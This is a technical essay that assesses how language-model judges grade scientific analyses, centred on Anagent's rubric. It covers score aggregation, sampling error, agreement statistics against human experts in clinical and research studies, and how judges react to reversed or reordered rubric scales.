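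Weaker graders benefited more from lists. On BioTAQ, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 with the single rubric to 0.155 with the list of items, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.175 to 0.148, while the two larger models did slightly worse with the list. The error of GPT-4.1 mini, Anagent's judge, fell from 0.152 to 0.136 on BioTAQ but rose from 0.041 to 0.086 on TwistDNA. If small models need lists because they have trouble tracking several criteria at once, as Dev and colleagues think, the need should shrink as models improve, and all five models tested are well behind those of late 2026.

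Dev and colleagues also ran a small comparison with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was more accurate than the administrative assistants on the essays, by 3 percentage points after allowing for differences between graders. The difference of 1.5 points on biology was not statistically significant. An administrative assistant's essay grading took five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays in ten seconds for 19 cents.

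None of the four benchmarks involves analyzing a table or figure, and the graders gave each text one score instead of five. Still, the RAND study and Zhang's result together support keeping the five dimensions and the single call in a rubric like Anagent's, and putting the short list of key findings into the same prompt.

### From grades to a percentage

Guo and colleagues report the judge's results as percentages for 20 systems, with 300 analyses per system. Each analysis can earn up to 2 points on a dimension, so the most a system can earn is 600 points:

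percentage = 100 × (sum of the grades) / 600

Qwen3-VL-8B working alone scored 52.83 percent for accuracy, or 317 of 600 points. Guo and colleagues do not state this formula, but 98 of their 100 dimension scores correspond to a whole number of points. The exceptions are two completeness scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 24.88 and 25.13 percent. The overall averages include the same values, so a misprint seems unlikely. The judge may have failed to return a grade for some analyses.

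This kind of percentage is the points earned out of the points possible, so it doesn't show how many analyses are right. A score of 50 percent could mean that all 300 analyses got a 1 and need repair, or that 150 got a 2 and are ready to use while the other 150 got a 0 and are nearly worthless. Someone deciding whether to check every output would want to know how the scores were distributed.

The same total score can come from very different numbers of fully accurate analyses. Qwen3-VL-8B's 317 points could include as few as 17, if the other 283 analyses each got a 1, or as many as 158, if one analysis got a 1 and 141 got a 0. The judge could therefore have rated anywhere between 6 and 53 percent of the analyses fully accurate. Publishing the number of 0s, 1s and 2s for each dimension would remove the ambiguity and take very little space.

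Averaging also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2, which the anchors don't guarantee. In the example with ten findings, a writer who has left out six needs to add only one to move from 0 to 1, but five more to reach 2. Dev and colleagues instructed the human essay graders to treat the distances between neighboring scores as equal. Anagent's prompts contain no such instruction.

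### What the equal-weight average hides

The overall score adds a second layer of averaging, with each dimension counting for a fifth. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 53.50 percent working alone. As the four-model Anagent team, after both supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), it scored 66.97. Guo and colleagues report this as a gain of 25.18 percent, which is relative to the starting score. In percentage points the gain is 13.47, and it came from the five dimensions in very unequal amounts:

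| Dimension | Alone (%) | Trained team (%) | Gain (points) | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.50 | 56.50 | 10.00 | 15% |
| Completeness | 28.50 | 57.17 | 28.67 | 43% |
| Format | 68.33 | 79.33 | 11.00 | 16% |
| Clarity | 67.17 | 73.33 | 6.16 | 9% |
| Faithfulness | 57.00 | 68.50 | 11.50 | 17% |

The trained system mainly learned to include more of the content the judge checked for. Its accuracy also improved, but it still earned little more than half of the available accuracy points. Accuracy supplied just 15 percent of the rise in score from 53.50 to 66.97, so that rise doesn't imply that the system misreads tables much less often.

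Equal weights also let one quality make up for another. Ten points of format count as much as ten points of accuracy, although an editor can fix a citation command in seconds and may never notice a wrong number. This affects comparisons between systems with different strengths. The Anagent team built on Qwen3-VL-8B, without extra training, scored 61.70 overall, while the team built on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, after supervised fine-tuning, scored 63.47. The smaller model's lead comes from completeness, where it is ahead by 10.67 points. The two teams are nearly tied, at 59.34 and 59.42, on the average of accuracy and faithfulness, which measure whether the content is true.

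The ranking of closely matched systems can depend on the weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen2.5-VL-7B team leads the InternVL-3.5-8B team 67.27 to 67.00. If accuracy counts double, the InternVL team leads 65.22 to 65.11. Neither lead means much, but bolding the best score in a results table can make such a small difference look meaningful.

Ahuja's rubric for banking documents weights its dimensions differently for different tasks. For extracting figures from a document, numerical consistency counts for 25 percent of the score and usefulness for decisions counts for 5 percent. For drafting a memo, the weights are 5 and 20 percent. Ahuja set these weights from professional experience and lists several ways to derive them more carefully. Experts can compare the dimensions two at a time, which takes 21 comparisons for seven dimensions. A more rigorous method is to record which outputs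 reviewers accept and reject, and calculate which dimensions best predict their decisions. For scientific analyses, the equivalent would be to record which drafts researchers keep.

For the headline results, however, Ahuja uses equal weights, arguing that no plausible set of weights would change the main pattern. That is reasonable for the large gap between three commercial models, which score 4.09 to 4.31 out of 5, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B, which scores 3.15. But different weights could reverse the order of the top two models, which score 4.31 and 4.30. Equal weights are also a fair default for Anagent, as long as the five separate scores appear next to the average.

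### How much of a gain could be luck

Three hundred analyses are a sample, and a different 300 would have given somewhat different percentages. The uncertainty is greatest when half the grades are 0 and half are 2, because the grades are then as spread out as they can be, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error for one dimension is then

1.96 × 50 / √300 ≈ 5.7 points

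either way. If the grades are split evenly among 0, 1 and 2, the margin is 4.6 points, and the more the grades cluster at 1, the smaller it gets. For a difference between two systems graded on separate samples, the worst-case margin is larger, at 8.0 points, because both scores are uncertain.

The completeness gain of 28.67 percentage points from full training is far beyond that. Accuracy rises much less, from 52.83 to 54.17 percent, when Qwen3-VL-8B works as an untrained Anagent team instead of alone. That is an increase from 317 to 325 rubric points out of 600, equal to a net improvement of one level on eight of the 300 analyses. With separate samples, a difference of 1.34 percentage points could easily be chance.

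The comparison is more precise if both systems analyze the same 300 tasks, because task difficulty then affects both equally and only changes in grades matter. If eight analyses went up a level and none went down, the gain would be 1.3 points with a margin of about 0.9, and probably real. If 54 went up and 46 went down, the gain would still be 1.3 points, but the margin would be about 3.3. Guo and colleagues do not report how many grades went up and down, or whether every system analyzed the same 300 tasks, so we can't tell from this gain whether the untrained team reads tables more accurately.

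The results are more convincing together than individually. For all six open models, the untrained team scored higher than the single model on all five dimensions. The overall gains were only 2.0 to 3.9 points, but thirty increases out of thirty would be unlikely if the team made no difference. These are not thirty independent tests, since the same judge graded everything and may have graded the same tasks each time. Still, the most likely explanation is a small real improvement, at least as measured by this judge. The margin of error covers only the chance involved in sampling tasks, not any consistent bias the judge has toward a certain style.

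Grading costs about $45 per 100 analyses, so grading 300 costs $135 per system, or $2,700 for all 20. Halving the margin would take four times as many analyses, at $540 per system. Even if two systems were each graded on a separate sample of 7,319 analyses, as many as there are test tasks, the worst-case margin for the difference between them would be 1.6 points, which is more than the accuracy gain of 1.34. Grading both systems on the same tasks and publishing how many grades rose and how many fell would cost nothing extra.

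Guo and colleagues' price of 45 cents per analysis is surprisingly high. Dev and colleagues paid about 0.4 cents per essay for the larger GPT-4.1, less than a hundredth as much. Guo and colleagues don't break down their figure, which may include more than the call to the judge. If grading alone costs anything near what Dev and colleagues paid, a judge could grade the entire test set for less than the present sample cost.

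## Checking the grader against experts

Grading more analyses narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct for a judge that grades wrongly. To check a judge's accuracy, researchers have experts grade some of the same analyses with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's grades, and then compare the two sets of grades one analysis at a time.

### Choosing the analyses and the experts

The sample should resemble the work that the judge will grade later, with the same fields, writers and kinds of table and figure. When most of that work is good, a random sample contains few failures, which are the most important thing for a judge to catch. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), four language models wrote 6,400 answers to patients' questions about their eyes. The judge marked fewer than 5 percent of the answers as inaccurate, so a random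 sample of 640 would have included only about 30 of those. The researchers instead picked 640 answers, roughly half of which the judge had marked as inaccurate, and two eye doctors graded them.

The agreement rate in such a sample doesn't apply to the full set. Suppose the doctors had found errors in 5 percent of the answers that the judge passed. That would be only about 16 answers in the sample but about 300 in the full set, as many as the judge flagged. Anyone who adds extra failures to a sample has to weight the results back to the real proportions before quoting an overall figure.

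One expert is too few, because a disagreement with the judge could be the expert's mistake. Two experts show how much qualified people agree, and a third can break ties. They should grade independently before discussing anything, and preferably none of them should have written the reference analyses. In Bulla and colleagues' study, the more senior doctor had also written the reference answers that the judge used, which may have brought the judge's grades closer to that doctor's.

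The number of analyses needed depends on how precise the estimate of agreement has to be. If judge and expert agree 85 percent of the time, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 100 analyses and 4 points with 300. Researchers also have to exclude from this check any analyses they used to improve the judge's prompt. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, adjusted their prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then tested it unchanged on 1,285 real messages from surgical patients.

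### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of analyses to which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one grade is much more common than the others. If two graders each give a 2 to 95 of 100 analyses and a 1 to the other five, choosing at random without reading anything, they will both give a 2 to about 90 analyses (0.95 × 0.95), so their percent agreement will be about 90 percent.

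Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement the two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own mix of grades. For the two random graders, p_o and p_e are both about 0.90, so kappa is near 0. Kappa is negative when agreement is worse than chance.

Collaco and colleagues' results show the calculation on real data. Patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had sent messages to a chatbot about their operations. Physicians and the judge sorted each exchange into one of four classes:

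| Class | Physicians | Judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant question, good answer | 884 | 862 | 832 |
| Relevant question, bad answer | 324 | 344 | 294 |
| Off-topic message, handled properly | 44 | 51 | 42 |
| Off-topic message, handled improperly | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 1,285 | 1,285 | 1,196 |

The physicians and the judge agreed on 1,196 of 1,285 exchanges, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.931. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the physicians' share multiplied by the judge's share for each class, summed over the four classes, which gives 0.531. Kappa is then (0.931 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.85.

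Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information on an ordered scale. Weighted kappa, which Hong and colleagues used to test RULERS, doesn't:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa with quadratic weights counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Suppose an expert gives thirty 0s, forty 1s and thirty 2s, and two judges use the same mix of grades. Each judge disagrees with the expert on 20 analyses. The first judge only confuses 0 with 1, while the second only confuses 0 with 2. Plain kappa is 0.70 for both judges, but weighted kappa is 0.83 for the first and 0.33 for the second. The weighted scores better reflect the harm, since the second judge grades some worthless analyses as perfect.

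Krippendorff's alpha works in much the same way but can be used with any number of graders and with missing grades. To calculate it, researchers divide the disagreement among grades of the same analysis by the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled across analyses, then subtract the result from 1. They must choose how to measure disagreement, for example by counting every mismatch equally or by squaring the distance between grades. These two measures can give quite different alphas for the same grades, so papers should report which measure they used.

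Kappa and alpha can also be low when graders almost always agree, because a few disagreements lower them sharply when nearly every grade is the same. Some researchers therefore use Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in such cases. But the two graders who hand out 2s at random would score about 0.90 on it, so a high value doesn't show that a grader can find the rare bad analysis. Publishing the table of grades is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer. On a 0-to-2 scale, the table has only nine cells per dimension for each pair of graders.

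### Anagent's expert study

Guo and colleagues began with computer science, where experts assessed 100 analyses from each of two systems, then added electronic engineering, biomedicine, mathematics, statistics and economics. In each of the six fields, three experts independently graded 50 analyses by language models and 50 reference analyses, 600 in all. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote the model analyses, either alone or as an Anagent team, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. The results below use the dimension names from the prompts. All scores are percentages, and alpha means Krippendorff's alpha.

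| Dimension | Alone: judge | Alone: experts | Anagent: judge | Anagent: experts | Reference: experts | Alpha among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.23 | 52.57 | 59.34 | 64.52 | 92.78 | 0.92 |
| Completeness | 29.32 | 32.63 | 33.03 | 37.42 | 90.28 | 0.87 |
| Format | 70.22 | 72.18 | 76.36 | 80.60 | 99.37 | 0.97 |
| Clarity | 67.63 | 71.24 | 78.54 | 83.15 | 93.72 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness | 55.37 | 58.52 | 67.91 | 72.23 | 92.74 | 0.82 |
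| Overall | 54.15 | 57.43 | 63.04 | 67.58 | 93.78 | 0.89 |

The judge's average scores closely tracked the experts'. The experts gave higher scores in all ten comparisons, by 2 to 5 points, but both sets of scores put the five dimensions in the same order for each system. Anagent's overall gain was 8.89 points in the judge's scores and 10.15 in the experts'. According to Guo and colleagues, the experts' preference for Anagent was statistically significant on every dimension.

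The experts also found a large gap between Anagent's analyses and the reference analyses by the papers' own authors, especially on completeness (37.42 versus 90.28). It is unclear which version of Anagent the experts graded. The judge's completeness score of 33.03 is close to the untrained team's 31.83 in the main results, but the judge's overall score is closer to the fine-tuned team's 63.47. Guo and colleagues also don't say how many of the 50 model analyses per field came from each system.

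The alphas, from 0.82 to 0.97, measure how well the experts agreed with one another. They are very high for grades on scientific prose, possibly in part because they cover both model and reference analyses. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they calculated alpha on the model analyses, the reference analyses or both together. Suppose two experts give every reference analysis a 2 and independently pick 0 or 1 at random for every model analysis. Alpha is 0 on the model analyses alone. On an equal mix, alpha with squared distances is 0.82, because the experts agree that the reference analyses are better than the model's. Nothing suggests that Anagent's experts graded at random, but a separate alpha for the model analyses would show whether mixing the two kinds inflated the agreement.

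The study contains no figure for how often the judge and an expert gave the same analysis the same grade, and matching averages cannot replace it. In this made-up example, a judge and an expert grade six analyses for accuracy:

| Analysis | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Judge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The averages are identical, yet the two never agree, and kappa is −0.5. Disagreements also mostly cancelled out in a real study by Collaco and colleagues. The chatbot's accuracy was 72.2 percent by the physicians' labels and 71.1 percent by the judge's, although the two classified 89 exchanges differently. The judge rejected 50 responses that the physicians accepted and accepted 35 that they rejected. The other four disagreements were only about whether a message was on topic.

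A judge can still rank systems correctly if its errors cancel in the same way for every system. Anagent's expert study is decent evidence that GPT-4.1-mini ranks these two systems correctly. Cancelling errors don't help a critic, because a wrong 0 on one draft still harms that draft even if a wrong 2 elsewhere balances the average.

### Agreement by dimension in clinical text

Medical researchers have published the kind of comparison that Anagent's study lacks. Bulla and colleagues' judge was a panel of models. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 each compared an answer with the reference answer, and Llama 3.3 70B decided when they disagreed. Accuracy was a yes-or-no grade, while completeness and empathy had three levels. The plain kappas were:

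| Dimension | Judge and senior doctor | Judge and junior doctor | The two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

Weighting barely changes the completeness figures, which become 0.450, 0.500 and 0.575. A completeness grade of 3 meant the answer addressed every explicit medical question in the patient's message. The messages were unedited YouTube comments, and Bulla and colleagues think the graders disagreed about which parts of a comment were questions and which were background. For scientific analyses, a fixed list of key findings would remove much of this ambiguity.

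Collaco and colleagues' judge was also stricter about completeness than the physicians were. Of the 50 good answers it called bad, it rejected half for being incomplete or not specific enough, for instance for discussing recovery without giving the timing the patient had asked about. The high overall kappa of 0.85 comes from a favorable setting, in which the classes had detailed definitions and the judge could consult approved medical guidance. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote and graded the chatbot's answers, so self-preference is possible, though the judge's overall score for the chatbot was slightly lower than the physicians'.

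The experts themselves disagreed in a much smaller study, *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's o3 model recommended treatments in ten cases of childhood arthritis. Three rheumatologists and a GPT-5 judge graded each recommendation as 1 (unacceptable), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (excellent).

The rheumatologists agreed 93 percent of the time on safety, with a Gwet coefficient of 0.96. The percentage must measure agreement on whether a recommendation was acceptable at all, not on its exact grade. Judging by the averages, one rheumatologist gave nine 2s and a 3 while another gave eight 3s and two 2s, so those two could have given the same grade in at most three of the ten cases. The coefficient can't come from the same acceptable-or-not ratings, because correcting for chance never raises agreement.

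For factual consistency, the three rheumatologists' pairwise agreement was 33 percent and the coefficient was −0.19. An agreement of 33 percent is the lowest possible when three people choose between two options, because at least one pair always agrees. The rheumatologists had split two to one on every case. Adding GPT-5 as a fourth grader raised the coefficient to 0.11, but that figure covers all four graders and doesn't show how well GPT-5 matched the experts. GPT-5 gave the same factual grade as one of the rheumatologists in eight cases out of ten. If Barbaric and colleagues had asked only that rheumatologist, GPT-5 would have looked reliable on a dimension where the experts had no common standard.

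### An audit of six judges

The widest test of judges on clinical text is a German study, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026). It compared six models with clinical experts at one hospital. The models had 24 to 235 billion parameters, and hospitals can run all of them on their own computers. They graded 105 summaries of medical reports and 97 summaries of nursing records, mostly on a scale of 1 to 5. They also compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries and looked for errors in 710 sections of letters to cancer patients.

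Results varied more between criteria than between judges. On the nursing summaries, every judge's scores for how comprehensible, organized and succinct the text was were as close to the experts' scores as the experts' were to one another's. On the report summaries, every judge's score for "succinct" was off by more than a full level on average. The criterion had the same name and scale in both sets, so a judge that passes a check on one kind of document may fail on another.

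Pakull and colleagues then asked what would change if a judge replaced the experts. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with example gradings in its prompt, one of the better-aligned combinations. It chose a different level from the experts in 57.2 percent of decisions. Yet Gwet's coefficient for the judges on these summaries, pooled across criteria, was between 0.62 and 0.87. The coefficient can be high even when a judge is slightly wrong most of the time, because it uses quadratic weights. With these weights, a one-level disagreement on a five-level scale counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-level one.

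The judge's grades were also biased. For "accurate", it graded the report summaries two-thirds of a level higher than the experts did on average, and the share it graded too high exceeded the share it graded too low by 64 percentage points. For "thorough", it graded the nursing summaries about one level too low. A researcher can correct for a constant bias, but the grades for "useful" were on average too high on the report summaries and too low on the nursing summaries, so a correction based on one set could make the grades on the other worse.

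The letters to cancer patients show the weakness of Gwet's coefficient when errors are rare. One configuration of Qwen3-235B caught 90 percent of the errors that oncologists had marked as major or critical, but it raised many false alarms and had the lowest coefficient, 0.52. A configuration of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, caught 13 percent of these errors but had a higher coefficient. The share of errors caught and the number of false alarms are more useful than any single measure of agreement for judging how well a model spots dangerous errors.

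Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges diverged from the experts most where the experts were unanimous, which should be the easy cases. This finding depends on their measure, which compares the whole spread of the experts' grades with the judge's grades. When all the experts choose a 4, a judge that chooses a 5 falls outside the spread, but if the experts are divided, a 5 may fall inside it. By the simpler measure of distance from the experts' median grade, the judges did slightly better on the unanimous cases.

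### Checking items in research reports

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a test set called RuVerBench in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* It is closer to scientific analysis than clinical summaries are in one respect, because 1,615 of its 2,458 items concern research reports that language models wrote. The rest concern computer programming. Each report item pairs a report with one yes-or-no criterion, and the judge decides whether the report meets it. The reports average 7,100 tokens, so the relevant passage may be hard to find.

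Two groups of people labeled every item independently, agreed on 90.4 percent of them (kappa 0.808), and then resolved their differences by going back to the evidence. Peng and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, on which random answers score 50 percent. It is the average of how often a judge is right about criteria the report meets and how often it is right about criteria the report doesn't meet.

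| Grader | Format | Logic | Numbers | Facts | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.6 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The best judge matched people, who scored 94.49 on average against the final labels. The people had an advantage because the final labels came from their own work, so the judge's result is stronger than it looks. Sixteen of the 18 models did better on format than on logic. Model choice also matters, since a nine-billion-parameter model came within 7 points of the best, while an older model of about the same size barely beat chance.

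These are favorable conditions for a judge. Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, along with those that called for a subjective preference or combined several conditions. Each remaining criterion names what to look for, and the report and its context contain everything needed to check it. The task resembles checking a draft against a saved list of key findings, so the result supports grading completeness that way. It is weaker evidence that a judge can check claims against a table without being told which claim may be wrong.

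Small error rates also add up when a judge checks a list of findings. If a judge has a 94.7 percent chance of being right on each of five findings, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for 76 percent of analyses. A single mistake can change a completeness grade.

### Interpretations that go beyond the words

Much of a good analysis is interpretation, which has no checklist. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model judges interpretation. Five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 sentences. Three people from a team of four graded each of 60 sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, preservation of nuance and coherence.

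The judge ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human graders did, though its scores differed considerably from theirs. Its coherence grades followed the human averages most closely. On single excerpts, its grades for faithfulness and correctness often didn't match the human grades, especially when a good interpretation departed from the speaker's literal words. Han and colleagues conclude that such a judge can help eliminate weak models but can't replace human readers.

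The comparison between models used only twelve sentences per model, so the ranking could easily change with a different sample. The judge also used a standard set of criteria from Amazon's evaluation service instead of the human graders' rubric, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the pattern is consistent with the difficulty of scoring faithfulness in Anagent's rubric, where a sound inference that isn't in the reference text can look made up.

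### Which dimensions a grader can grade

The evidence for language-model graders is strongest on format and clarity, as in the results on research reports and nursing summaries. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes another study, by Diekmann and colleagues, in which five open models graded 1,080 answers to medical questions. The models' average accuracy against three clinicians was 0.990 for grammar, 0.976 for agreement with the scientific consensus, 0.682 for missing content and 0.486 for empathy.

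The high figures need some caution because most answers were fine, so a judge that called every answer fine would also have scored well. But the models also caught nearly all of 35 plausible-looking answers that Diekmann and colleagues had deliberately made false. The low figure for empathy contrasts with the kappas of 0.74 to 0.79 in the study of eye patients, where a score of 3 required explicit emotional acknowledgment or support. Even a subjective-sounding quality may be gradable if the rubric ties the score to something a reader can point to in the text.

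A judge can grade accuracy when it has something reliable to check against, such as the reference answers in Bulla and colleagues' study or the medical guidance in Collaco and colleagues'. Anagent's judge has the reference analysis but may not have the table, so the results of those studies may not apply to numbers that appear only in the table.

Completeness is the weakest dimension in most of these studies, and a better model may not fix this unless the graders share a list of key findings. Faithfulness has the least evidence. None of these studies tests a judge on whether a table supports each claim in a written analysis, and Anagent's experts agreed with one another least on faithfulness, though their alpha was still 0.82.

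Expert disagreement limits what a check can establish, but a judge can still agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree with each other 82 percent of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90 percent of the time. This is why the judge of answers to eye patients could agree with both doctors on accuracy more than the doctors agreed with each other. That pattern doesn't show that the judge was better than the doctors, because a judge that shared some of their mistakes could also produce it.

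On completeness, the doctors agreed only modestly with each other, and the judge agreed with them even less, so both the rubric and the judge had room to improve. On factual consistency in the arthritis cases, the rheumatologists had no agreed answer for GPT-5 to match, and they would have had to settle what the criterion meant before testing any judge on it. If Anagent's experts agreed as well as the alphas suggest, their grades are a good standard, and Guo and colleagues could compare them with the judge's grades on the same analyses without any new grading.

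## When the rubric's wording and numbering change the grade

Comparing a judge's grades with experts' grades shows how good the judge's grades are under one prompt. Another prompt with the same meaning, such as one that lists the five dimensions in a different order, might produce different grades. Researchers test for this by keeping the analysis fixed, changing only how the rubric is presented, and counting the grades that change.

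### Grading the same analysis twice

These tests need a baseline, because a grader's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges grade the same texts twice with identical prompts. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, but test-retest agreement still ranged from 64 to 98 percent, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found agreement of 86 to 93 percent for three of the cheaper models of 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

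Most of this noise averages out over many texts. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, regraded 100 reports with slightly condensed instructions. A single report's score typically varied by 4.1 points, but a system's average over 98 tasks typically varied by only 0.42 points. A critic works on a single draft, so its grades are subject to the larger variation.

A judge's noise can still matter when two systems have close scores. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, gpt-5.4 changed 14 percent of its grades for news summaries when it repeated the grading with nothing changed. If Anagent's judge changed grades at the same rate, always by one level and equally often up and down, regrading the same 300 analyses could shift one dimension's score by about 2 percentage points either way. The untrained Anagent team's accuracy score was 1.34 points higher than that of Qwen3-VL-8B working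 alone, so a second run of the judge might erase the gain.

Averaging several gradings of each analysis reduces this noise but doesn't correct a consistent bias toward a certain number or place in a list.

### Reversing the numbers

Kim and colleagues' main test checks whether a grader goes by the anchors or by the numbers attached to them. On Anagent's completeness scale it would work like this:

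1. Grade the analysis with the usual rubric, in which 2 means that all key analyses are present and 0 means that most are missing.
2. Grade it again with the numbers swapped, so that 0 means all present and 2 means most missing.
3. Map the second grade back by subtracting it from 2. (In general, subtract it from the sum of the lowest and highest levels.)
4. Over many analyses, count how often the mapped grade matches the first one.
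5. Grade everything once more with the usual rubric, and count how often those grades match the first ones.
6. Subtract the agreement in step 4 from the agreement in step 5.

The result is how much more disagreement reversing the scale causes than a plain repeat would. If a grader follows the anchors, its score for a complete analysis will switch from 2 to 0, which maps back to 2. A grader that treats high numbers as good regardless of the rubric's definitions will answer 2 again, which maps back to 0.

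Seven judges and five benchmarks made 35 pairings. In 30 of them, the extra disagreement exceeded 0.02, which Kim and colleagues used as a rough allowance for noise. In 25 of those 30, the 95 percent confidence interval also lay entirely above zero. The table gives the results for six of the judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The seventh, Qwen3.5-122B, had an extra disagreement of 0.049.

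| Judge | Agreement on a plain repeat | Agreement after reversal | Extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 each kept the same grade about 81 percent of the time after the numbering was reversed, so they would look equally robust without the plain repeat. Gemma almost never changes a grade on a plain repeat, which means nearly all of its disagreement came from the new numbering, while most of gpt-5.4's was ordinary noise. Of the seven judges, Gemma ranks second on agreement after reversal and sixth on extra disagreement, meaning disagreement beyond what a plain repeat produces.

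The subtraction may slightly bias the comparison against a steady judge like Gemma. Some analyses fall on the border between two grades, where any small change to the prompt could change the grade. A noisy judge's borderline grades already change when the same prompt is repeated, so the subtraction removes them, while a steady judge's change only when the prompt does, so they all count as extra disagreement. A third prompt with a harmless rewording and the usual numbers would separate sensitivity to numbering from sensitivity to wording in general.

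The reversed-scale test matters to anyone who writes anchors, even though nobody is likely to use such a scale in practice. If a grader partly ignores the rubric's definition of a 2, a more careful definition will improve its grades less than the rubric's author expects.

For six of the seven judges, reversal disturbed coherence or relevance most and consistency least. The exception was gpt-5.4, whose largest extra disagreement (0.087) was on consistency. Consistency means agreement with the source article, and Kim and colleagues hypothesize that it held up better because the judge can check the summary against that article. If they are right, Anagent's clarity grades should be more sensitive to numbering than its accuracy grades, provided the grader can see the table.

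As a remedy, Kim and colleagues averaged the usual grade with the grade from the reversed scale, converted back to the original scale. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, averaging raised the correlation with those ratings by 0.003 to 0.040 over a single grade in 13 of 14 cases. On the three benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two answers, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases.

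Any two gradings might do better than one, however, so the fair test is to compare mixing directions with using two gradings in the same direction. Kim and colleagues did this for the four open models on all five benchmarks. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both a pair of usual gradings and a pair of reversed ones in any of the 20 cases. With Gemma on RewardBench, for example, mixing was 2.84 percentage points better than two usual gradings but only 0.19 better than two reversed ones. Averaging both directions therefore mainly protects against having chosen the worse direction.

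### What carries over to three levels

Kim and colleagues used scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and the seven models they tested did not include GPT-4.1-mini, Anagent's judge. Their procedure works just as well on a 0-to-2 scale, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Exact agreement is easier to reach with fewer levels, so they compare judges only within a benchmark.

Reversal leaves the middle grade, 1, unchanged, so a judge that gives mostly 1s could pass the test even if it ignored the anchors completely. Anyone running the test on Anagent should also report the results separately for analyses that first received a 0 or a 2. A judge that repeats its 2 after reversal has rated a complete analysis as worthless, which is the largest error the scale allows. Judges may also have more trouble using 0 as the top grade than 1, but none of the five benchmarks included a zero.

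The test requires grading each analysis two more times, which would cost only $270 for a sample of 300 at Guo and colleagues' price.

### The order of levels and dimensions

Some models choose a rubric level partly because of its position in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, kept each number attached to its anchor but rotated the list, for example to 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. Every level appeared equally often in every position across ten versions, so a judge with no position preference would choose each of the five positions 20 percent of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions nearly evenly. Because Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B have opposite preferences, no single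 correction can suit both.

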